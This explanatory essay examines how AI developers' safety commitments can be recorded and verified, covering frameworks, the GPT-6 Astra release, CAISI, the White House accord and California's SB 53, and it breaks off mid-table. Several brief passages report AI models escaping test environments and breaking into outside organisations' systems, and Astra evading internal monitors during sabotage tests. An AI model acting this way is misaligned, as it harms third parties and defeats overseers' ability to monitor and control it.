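# Recording and verifying AI developers' safety commitments and upgrades

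## Safety commitments, upgrades and verification: the basic ideas

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. These companies make safety commitments, which are stated promises to do, or not do, something related to the safety of their models. A company might promise to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or to keep thieves from copying the model. Some of these promises are voluntary and some now have legal force. Either way, the company and its regulator have to keep agreeing, over months and years, on what the company promised and what it has done since.

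Developers make many of their safety commitments in a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which risks the developer tests for, which results trigger action and what action follows. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. All twelve frameworks describe measures against misuse of a released model, but only nine define the capability level at which new protections become necessary, and only eight include conditions for halting development. The risks they cover most often are cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

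A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk from a model, such as a filter on dangerous requests or protection of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model. A safety upgrade is a new or stronger safeguard, test or control that a developer has agreed to put in place.

### An upgrade from test to release

OpenAI's release of a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how an upgrade is supposed to work. The promise behind it dates from April 2025, when OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two thresholds for cyberattack capability. OpenAI promised not to release a model that reached the lower threshold, High, until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model still in development reaches the upper threshold, Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has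 specified what safeguards and security would be adequate. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's network access, monitored all its agentic work and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter controls. In one of the tests that followed, experts set Astra against a hardened web browser, and it chained together previously unknown flaws until it could run commands on the underlying machine. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that the model met the threshold, and describes the safeguards the company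 had added. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model out of its refusals), against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated monitors would stop actions that looked unauthorised, and only a small group of testers would at first get the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

So a test found a dangerous capability, and the developer strengthened its safeguards before release. The order is not always this clear. A developer may upgrade before any test settles whether it needs to. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains why the company did this in 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it was sure the model needed. Even in the Astra case, an outsider would struggle to confirm the sequence. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for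 longer, restarting the largest on 28 August, but neither of its two posts gives the date on which it finished specifying a Critical standard. Whether this amounted to the promised halt depends on how "further development" is interpreted.

OpenAI has since made the sequence more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches the public. OpenAI also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

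### Why developer and regulator drift apart

A regulator and a developer who fully agree when the developer makes a promise will later come to disagree for several reasons, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

Models change quickly. OpenAI gave more frequent releases as one of its reasons for rewriting its framework in 2025. A model's uses can also change after release. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI (2026) updated the change log of the model's system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, to record that Astra now powered always-on agents called dots. A regulator with only the 3 September version of the card would have an accurate account of the model at launch but would not know about this change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

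The developer also holds nearly all the information. Every figure in the Astra story above comes from OpenAI, although the company said that government agencies and outside safety organisations would test the model too. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since details of how a model might help with a chemical attack could help an attacker. But it leaves outsiders dependent on the company they are supposed to check. They are most dependent when it comes to internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, which may happen long before public release or without one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that the companies also hold much of the relevant technical expertise.

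When people change jobs, they take with them the memory of what a clause was meant to achieve. According to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, Johannes Heidecke, who had been at OpenAI since 2021 and led its safety work, left in July 2026, and Saachi Jain took over provisionally while the company merged its safety and research teams. People also move between sectors. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has gone to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to OpenAI.

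The wording of a commitment can also be disputed. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused the company of skipping the protection against misalignment that its own framework required at that level. A misaligned model deceives its developers or otherwise works against what they intend. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that can also operate independently over long periods, which it believed this model could not do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the company nonetheless called its own wording "ambiguous".

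The dispute arose from the wording and layout of a table in which OpenAI listed risks and required safeguards in neighbouring columns. The safeguards column states the misalignment requirement without any condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with", on which OpenAI relied, appears in the column describing the risk. The watchdog's reading seems more natural, since one looks for duties in the column that lists them, but OpenAI's reading had some basis in the text. OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and used substitute measures, so even on its own interpretation an outsider could not easily have checked whether the condition applied.

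A similar dispute arose in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside experts thought the models had met the Critical threshold. But that threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and even the Midas Project's founder allowed that the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough to qualify (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). Definitions can also vary within a company. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that covers legal duties, OpenAI warns that the two texts may define catastrophic risk differently.

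### Four questions that often run together

Arguments about whether a developer "kept its word" tend to mix up four separate questions:

1. Was a promise made?
2. Was it kept?
3. Does it still hold for the current system?
4. Was it enough for safety?

It can be hard to tell what a developer has committed to. xAI's framework, in the passage METR quotes, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which doesn't commit it to anything. METR also describes several common elements of the frameworks, including outside oversight, as intentions.

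An episode at Anthropic shows why the second and third questions are hard to separate. In its first framework, of September 2023, the company promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having publicly defined the fourth. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, treats this as a retreat. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the 2023 text was "outdated" and pointed to a revision of October 2024. If the revision did remove the duty, the promise ended before it was due, so the company neither kept it nor broke it. Asking only whether the promise was kept would miss this, as well as the question of whether the company should have been free to drop it.

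Such revisions are routine. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new class of capability levels to its framework in April 2026, seven months after the previous version. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A promise can also become outdated without any change to its text, when the evidence for it concerns a version of the model that nobody uses any more.

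A developer can keep its safety promises and still leave a serious risk in place. OpenAI promised monitoring for Astra and deployed it widely. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and sometimes succeeded in evading the internal monitors when testers told it to during certain sabotage tasks. Whether a promise is enough also depends on how severe a harm must be for the promise to cover it. OpenAI's framework addresses "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

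### What makes a commitment checkable

Larkfield, an invented developer, announces, "We will keep strengthening our cyber safeguards as our models become more capable." Larkfield can hardly break this promise, because any improvement would satisfy it. A checkable commitment needs seven parts, and the table shows Larkfield's sentence rewritten to include them.

| Part | What it settles | Larkfield's promise, rewritten |
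|---|---|---|
| Who | The person who answers for it | Larkfield's chief security officer |
| What | An action that others can observe | will install a filter that blocks at least 95% of the attack requests in a test set held by the regulator |
| Trigger | The event that starts the duty | once any Larkfield model, released or internal, builds a working attack on an unknown software flaw without human help. |
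| Deadline | When the work must be complete | The filter must be running before the model's public release, and within 30 days for internal deployment. |
| Evidence | What the company must hand over | Larkfield will file the test results, the exact model version and the filter's start date. |
| Checker | Who confirms it | An evaluator chosen by the regulator will rerun the test on the version in use. |
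| Consequence | What follows a failure | If the filter fails or is late, Larkfield will withdraw the model until it passes, and the regulator will publish the failure. |

That evidence fits naturally in a status record, a list that the developer and regulator share and keep current. It records each commitment, its state, its evidence and the system version it applies to.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers the first few parts fairly well: a responsible company, an action (halt) and a trigger. The evidence is less settled, because the company left the "Critical standard" to be specified later. The checkers are all internal. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The entry for the threshold includes no penalty for failing to halt.

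A precise promise can become uninformative, though, unless somebody keeps its tests up to date. Astra scored 100% when OpenAI tested it on ExploitBench, a public set of hacking tasks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new set from recently disclosed flaws. If a regulator had written ExploitBench into a promise in 2025, that promise would still be perfectly checkable but not very informative. Microsoft gives a similar reason for describing its thresholds in words, while xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

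### Evaluation, verification and audit

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, OpenAI evaluated Astra by measuring how often it refused cyber requests.

Verification means confirming that a particular statement is true, which is roughly how Brundage and colleagues define it. The confirmation is worth little to an outsider unless it rests on evidence the developer does not solely control. To verify the 91.5% figure, someone other than the developer would have to run the tests, or watch them run, and establish that the tested model was the one customers received. Attestations and append-only logs can help with the second task. An attestation is a signed statement produced by hardware about which software or model it is running. An append-only log is a record that accepts new entries and whose existing entries cannot be changed or removed unnoticed.

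An audit is broader than an evaluation, because an outside body systematically examines the company, verifies its claims and judges its practices against a standard. An auditor of the Astra release would want the refusal figure, but also the records of the August pause, the names of those who approved the restart and some account of what the board committee knew. A company can therefore pass every evaluation and still fail an audit, for instance because its staff ran the right tests after the decision to release.

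### From voluntary promises to law

The main events so far are few:

- July 2023: leading developers make voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI (2023) reported on its progress that October, before the first AI Safety Summit in the UK.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first safety framework. OpenAI's follows in December.
- May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and agree to publish frameworks. METR counted four more signatories by the end of 2025.
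- August 2025: the duty to adopt such a framework takes effect under the European Union's AI Act.
- January 2026: California's SB 53, passed the year before, comes into force. Similar measures follow in New York and Illinois.
- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported. President Trump called it "morally binding", in the words quoted by Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

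There are now both laws and voluntary promises on AI safety, and people who want developers held to their word disagree about how to do it. Some favour informal arrangements in which a developer's specialists and a government's talk regularly, with trust and discretion but no published, enforceable list of promises, because they expect this to produce more candour. Others want the promises in writing, with a record of their status that both sides can consult when memories differ or staff leave. Some oppose fixed promises, arguing that nobody understands the risks well enough yet and that developers should be free to revise their commitments as long as they publish risk reports, which are written arguments with evidence about how much risk their current models pose. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to have access to confidential material, because they think outsiders are right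 to distrust companies that check their own work.

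## The case for informal arrangements between experts

Supporters of informal arrangements between experts see the lack of a published list of promises as an advantage. They argue that an engineer at a frontier developer who suspects a model can find dangerous software flaws will speak up sooner to a government specialist who will not repeat the remark in a hearing or file it where a plaintiff's lawyer can find it. The two can act within days because they need no agreed text before they start. They can also discuss details that neither could publish, such as how an attack works, and use their judgement where no accepted standard exists.

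There is often no accepted standard in AI. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), said there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world, even when they book a flight. Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so a rule based on them would have passed an agent that made a huge mistake along the way. Semafor's *View*, a column defending the White House's secrecy about its model tests, compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and engineering. By this account, the government doesn't yet have a standard for a safe model, so it isn't hiding one.

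### French nuclear safety, 1960–1985

France ran its nuclear power programme largely through conversation between experts for about 25 years. Mangeon and Pallez (2018) worked out how it did this from about 300 documents and a few interviews in *Supplely regulating nuclear risks*.

Formal safety review of France's nuclear installations began in 1960, when the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) set up a single commission to examine them all, as Mangeon and Bouchain recount in *En quête d'archives* (2024). The CEA had developed France's nuclear weapons as well as its early reactors. When the state electricity company, EDF, wanted to build and then run a power station, it wrote a report on the risks and the protective measures, and the CEA's experts reviewed it. The two organisations sometimes could not agree, so in 1968 a wider group took over the review, with members from the CEA, EDF and the Ministry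 of Industry. EDF therefore had seats in the group that judged its own reports. In the 1970s the government added a small regulator and a dedicated institute of experts, but both, like EDF, came under the Ministry of Industry.

France's nuclear experts knew each other well. They came from the same schools, moved between the same organisations and were confident that engineering could settle their disputes. EDF's engineers learned about reactors at the CEA's own training institute, and the regulator's first offices were on a CEA site. EDF was also the only company running nuclear power stations in France, while in 1980 the United States had about a dozen such companies and Germany had five. French experts called the system "technical dialogue", and foreign observers called it "French cooking".

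Between 1977 and 1984 the ministry did put some of its wishes in writing, in five "letters of orientation" to EDF on the main safety choices for new power stations. The regulator, the expert institute and EDF had worked on the letters together. The letters imposed no obligations, and the ministry did not publish them.

In its first letter, in July 1977, the ministry wrote that the probability of a reactor causing "unacceptable consequences" should be no more than one in a million per year. EDF answered in October that the recommendation to use probabilities was "not well founded" and in any case premature. In March 1978 the ministry gave way and wrote that its figures were only orders of magnitude.

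EDF was running 58 reactors in 2016. By a rough calculation, the chance of such an accident somewhere in France over 40 years would be at most about 0.2% under the original limit (58 × 40 ÷ 1,000,000). If the "order of magnitude" concession allows a factor of ten, the chance could exceed 2% with EDF still following the guidance.

Supporters of technical dialogue can argue that the experts were right to drop the number. Probabilistic analysis of reactor accidents was new, and many French engineers thought that a safety case based only on statistics would displace the discussion that found the real problems. A binding limit might have made them defend a figure that nobody could calculate reliably. But the exchange is also what we would expect if a large company had simply overpowered a weak regulator, and the regulator then had a small staff and little technical competence. Even with the letters,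 Mangeon and Pallez could not fully reconstruct the negotiation.

The French system seems to have been fast. France took six years on average to build a nuclear power station, compared with ten in the United States. One French expert complained in 1974 that a US permit could take two years. But some of the difference must come from France having a single operator, and fast construction doesn't show that hazards were fixed quickly.

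Unpublished, non-binding rules had attractions besides candour. Antinuclear groups were challenging building permits in court, and Mangeon and Pallez think officials probably kept technical rules non-binding partly to avoid public hearings and controversy. But when a French consortium bid in 1974 to build two reactors at Koeberg in South Africa, the buyer criticised the offer for resting on weak national regulations. The buyer had taken no part in the dialogue between French experts, so it had little reason to trust it. The French won anyway, after Dutch politicians objected to their country's part in the leading American bid and the German financing fell short. EDF and Framatome, the company that made the reactors, still concluded that they needed written rules to win further contracts, and began codifying their practices. French regulation moved towards published, binding rules much later,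 with a 2006 law and then more quickly after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

### Early access to models in the US and UK

The closest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department that tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

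Under these agreements, a developer gives CAISI a model before releasing it to the public. Developers often reduce or remove the model's safeguards first, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Specialists from other parts of government may take part, and the testing can take place in classified settings. CAISI can also test a model again after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not yet been released. CAISI also described the agreements as flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI, which makes them a practical example of the argument from judgement.

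The government gets early knowledge of what models can do and of how American AI compares with foreign AI. The developers get a main point of contact in the government and test results they can use to improve their products if they choose. The public gets much less. CAISI's May announcement gives the number of evaluations but no list of the models, no findings and no account of what any developer changed as a result.

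Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government created in 2023, works in a similar way. Developers voluntarily let it test models before release, which gives the government early warning and gives the developers the benefit of the institute's testing expertise. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a September 2026 letter in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, credited "trusted relationships" for this access. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic had not given it Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of American organisations. De Zoete was writing to a parliamentary committee, so Parliament at least learned that the institute lacked access to that model. Mint's account of the letter does not include what the testers advised OpenAI or whether the company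 acted on it.

### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write, by 1 August, a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that they finished on time and briefed companies privately. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. The government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

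The White House had still not published the framework in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A smaller company would have to decide whether to volunteer for a review whose terms only its larger competitors had seen.

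The framework still appears to be unpublished. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The cryptography exchange

The best evidence for informal arrangements in AI comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online communication secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been talking privately since the summer with CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The companies said they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break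 encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to newer forms of encryption, sooner than even OpenAI and Anthropic had expected. Three days later, the two companies confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also moved up their own systems' switch to the newer encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

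Rival companies told the government about discoveries they could not safely have published, which then stayed secret for months. VandeHei calls this "smart, proactive thinking". The case is weaker evidence that informal arrangements are fast, because months passed between the first conversations and the public warning. It also does not show that the arrangement had to be informal, since a law requiring developers to report such discoveries in confidence might have produced the same disclosure.

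### Dependence on political favour

An arrangement based on trust can change when the people in charge change. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025 and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress had been asking why since August.

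Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Defenders reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A White House official also cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as a practical reason for the move. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the centre's main role more or less unchanged after the first renaming, and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived a change of president. These points are reasonable, but they don't answer the worry about findings, because the centre cannot show that its findings are unaltered if it publishes nothing.

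Britain's access proved fragile too. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said that these are American companies and that the government wanted to secure its own systems first. British officials played down the effect. The administration reversed its request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. A defender of informal arrangements can fairly say that officials corrected the mistake quickly. But the British testers had no agreement to invoke in the meantime, and the next request may last longer.

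Political favour also affects how candid developers are. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that in June the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic after a dispute involving the Pentagon. A developer that expects one part of a department to punish it has less reason to confide in another part.

### Whether anyone followed the advice

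Coverage of the cryptography exchange doesn't establish whether any company paused its research. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. In *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), AFP interpreted the joint statement as a sign that the two companies were continuing their tests, and it got no immediate reply from the NSA. The companies may not have promised anything, since it isn't clear that any of them agreed to the request.

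VandeHei also reported that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. If his report is right, informal advice in the United States sometimes has the force of an order, and outsiders don't know which models the government stopped or why. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* warns that people will suspect favouritism when the government approves a model and political motives when it blocks one.

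Defenders reply that the government knows the answers, and that telling the public would also tell adversaries. News that a company had paused a particular line of research could show a rival where to look. Semafor's columnist adds that a government would want to keep early knowledge of cyber capabilities private anyway, because it has strategic value. Even the Homeland Security News Wire article accepts that some details should stay classified, but it objects to hiding the rest, such as the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. This objection seems right, because the need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold an attack method but a poor one to withhold the rules that determine which companies must show their models to the government.

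### What happens when people leave

CAISI has had little continuity in its leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, then took over as acting director. If Fall had reached an understanding with a developer by phone, Raman would know about it only if somebody had told him or written it down.

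A larger body set up alongside CAISI is an example of how little outsiders can later find out about a group's work. The government founded this consortium in 2024 to advise on measuring AI safety, and it grew to about 280 members. When officials relaunched it in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that they had never shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments with the public.

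Defenders of informal arrangements can point to France, where much of the institutional memory of nuclear regulation lay with the experts themselves. Pierre Messulam recalls in *Réguler les risques nucléaires par la souplesse* (2017) that he joined the French regulator in 1983, straight from his training as a state engineer, and stayed for four years. He returned in 1990 to sit on the expert group that reviewed reactors, and remained until 2001 while working for the national railway. But AI specialists change jobs far more often, and several companies now compete to hire them.

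The French also kept files, and historians know about the million-to-one limit and its withdrawal because the ministry and EDF argued by letter. An informal arrangement can also keep private files, which would let a new director find out what a predecessor had agreed. Some candour would be lost, since people speak more carefully when someone is taking notes. If the file listed each request, the developer's answer and the evidence that the developer had acted, it would be an unpublished status record.

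## The case for written commitments and a shared record of status

Publishing a company's commitments, rather than keeping them in a private file, lets people who had no part in the original understanding read them without relying on anyone's memory or goodwill. This helps, for example, a regulator's new director or a researcher who suspects that the company has dropped a promise.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports the case for putting commitments in writing. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published its requirements, and the people who draft the next version now know which sentence to fix. If OpenAI's specialists and the government's had relied on an unwritten understanding about misalignment safeguards, they could have interpreted it differently for years without finding out.

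Written commitments also let people see when a developer or government retreats from them. Anthropic's critics could ask what had become of the ASL-4 promise because they had both versions of the framework. Historians revealed the French ministry's retreat from its accident limit about 40 years later. Both retreats may have been right, but a company that retreats in public has to give a reason, and others can judge whether it is a good one.

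### What a status record adds

A company's written commitments don't show what it did after making them. For example, outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's framework alone when the company finished specifying its Critical standard for Astra. A status record would include that date. Aircraft maintenance and arms control treaties both depend on records of this kind.

The record starts from an agreed baseline, which consists of the exact words of each commitment, the version of the document they come from and the location of the master copy. Exact words matter because paraphrases introduce errors. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a law firm's summary of California's SB 53, lists the failures for which a developer can be fined but omits failure to follow its own framework, which is probably the most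 important. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes the companies as promising that their models will not access technical systems in "intended ways", where the signed text has "unintended". Both look like innocent mistakes, but a regulator working from either summary would enforce the wrong promise.

The record also needs a log of every change, with the old and new wording, the date, who asked for the change and why. The log should include requests that the other side refused, because repeated refusals show which commitments a party keeps trying to change. The record should also list each unfinished upgrade with an owner and a due date. The owner should be identified by post as well as by name, so that when someone like Heidecke leaves OpenAI, the record shows that the work has no owner until a successor signs for it.

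Each entry must also identify the system version its evidence applies to. Otherwise, a filter that passed its test in March will still appear to work in June, even if customers are using a different model by then.

The two sides will sometimes disagree about whether an item is finished. The record should then mark the entry "disputed" and give each side's reading, which is more useful than leaving the entry blank until they agree. OpenAI could have recorded its reading of its misalignment requirement this way before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but that reading only emerged afterwards, in a reply to a journalist.

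### A specimen entry

The entry below is invented. It follows Larkfield's promise of a filter that blocks at least 95% of attack requests, due within 30 days for internal deployment.

| Date | Event | State of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Larkfield and the regulator agree the text (framework version 3, clause 5.2). Owner: M. Lind, chief security officer. | Agreed, not triggered |
| 2 March | Build 4.0, which only staff use, writes a working attack on an unknown software flaw without human help. | Triggered; filter due 1 April |
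| 19 March | Larkfield switches on a filter for build 4.0 and files its own result: the filter blocks 482 of 500 attack requests (96.4%). | Installed, unconfirmed |
| 27 March | The outside evaluator runs the regulator's test set on build 4.0. The filter blocks 930 of 1,000 requests (93%). Larkfield withdraws the build, and the regulator publishes the failure. | Failed |
| 9 April | Lind leaves. P. Osei takes over as chief security officer and signs for the open item. | Failed; new owner |
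| 14 April | Larkfield asks to lower the pass mark to 92%. The regulator refuses, and both file their reasons. | Failed; text unchanged |
| 8 May | The evaluator tests a new filter on build 4.1. It blocks 968 of 1,000 requests (96.8%). | Closed for build 4.1 |
| 15 May | Larkfield releases build 4.1 to the public. | Closed for build 4.1 |
| 3 June | Larkfield prepares build 4.2, which has new tools for running code. | Open for build 4.2; test due before release |

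Larkfield could truthfully have announced on 20 March that it had installed the filter and that the filter had passed a test. Readers would have thought it had kept its promise. The entry shows that Larkfield ran the test itself and that nobody had yet confirmed the result.

If the regulator had granted the April request to lower the pass mark to 92%, the filter that failed in March would have passed without improvement. The regulator might have had good reason to agree, for instance if the test set turned out to contain harmless requests. The entry would then show that the item closed because the standard had changed, and anyone could ask why.

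### The White House accord as a test

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a good test of how far a written commitment can be checked, because the signers first made their promises without dates and added dates later. President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company committed to four "layers of controls and audits":

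1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that ensure it does not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
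4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The clause about hacking came after recent incidents of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models, running in test environments, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

The September text does poorly against the seven parts of a checkable commitment. It names the companies but no responsible officer, and it describes the actions in vague words such as "robust". Training and deployment trigger the first layer. The text sets no deadlines and does not require companies to hand over any evidence. The checkers are people the company employs or hires, or members of its board. Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the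 signers did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method.

On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies, and the White House published a set of dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five dated items, which are graded in the table. Each duty starts on a fixed date, so none of the five needs a separate trigger.

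| Promise | Who | What | Trigger | Deadline | Evidence | Checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Company only | Partly clear | Not needed | 31 December 2026 | None | None | None |
| Hire an external auditor | Company only | Clear | Not needed | 31 December 2026 | None | None | None |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Company only | Clear | Not needed | 31 December 2026 | The announcement | Anyone | None |
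| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Company only | Partly clear | Not needed | 31 January 2027 | None | None | None |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Company only | Unclear | Not needed | 31 January 2027, as an aim | None | None | None |

A journalist can check the promise to hire an auditor by asking each company on 1 January for the auditor's name and the date of the contract. A company that has neither has missed the deadline. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, give it a narrow scope and still keep its promise. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.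 Stan adds that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The roadmap is the easiest item for an outsider to check, because the announcement is itself the evidence. It also requires the least of the companies, since they can put whatever they like in it. The minimum standards are harder to check, because each company writes its own and may not publish them.

Outsiders can barely check the promise about the board meeting. According to the White House statement, as quoted by CNA (2026), the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January. A company whose committee never meets has still kept this promise if it tried, and only the company knows whether it tried. A checkable version, which would reveal nothing about any model, would read: "The committee will meet by 31 January, and by 7 February the company will publish the date, the names of the directors present and the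 number of unresolved findings."

A status record would also have shown that the commitments changed between the September and December texts. In September the companies committed to implementing controls, while in December they agreed to announce a process for implementing them and then to have minimum standards for them. On the plainest reading, there is still no date by which the controls must be running. The auditor's job also changed, from assessing whether controls work to monitoring "model safety", which could be broader or just vaguer. The two texts are also in different places, since Trump posted the first on Truth Social and the White House posted the second on one of its X accounts.

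The December dates, which came about nine weeks after the signing, are still an improvement because outsiders now know when to ask questions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters in September that the accord was only "a start", which seems fair. As of 6 December, none of the deadlines had passed, and the promises remained voluntary.

### How California turns a promise into a duty

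A legislature can make developers' safety commitments binding without writing the safety rules itself. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the developer still decides what to promise but must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

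The law applies to a "frontier developer", defined as a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

| Duty | Who must do it | When | Who sees the result |
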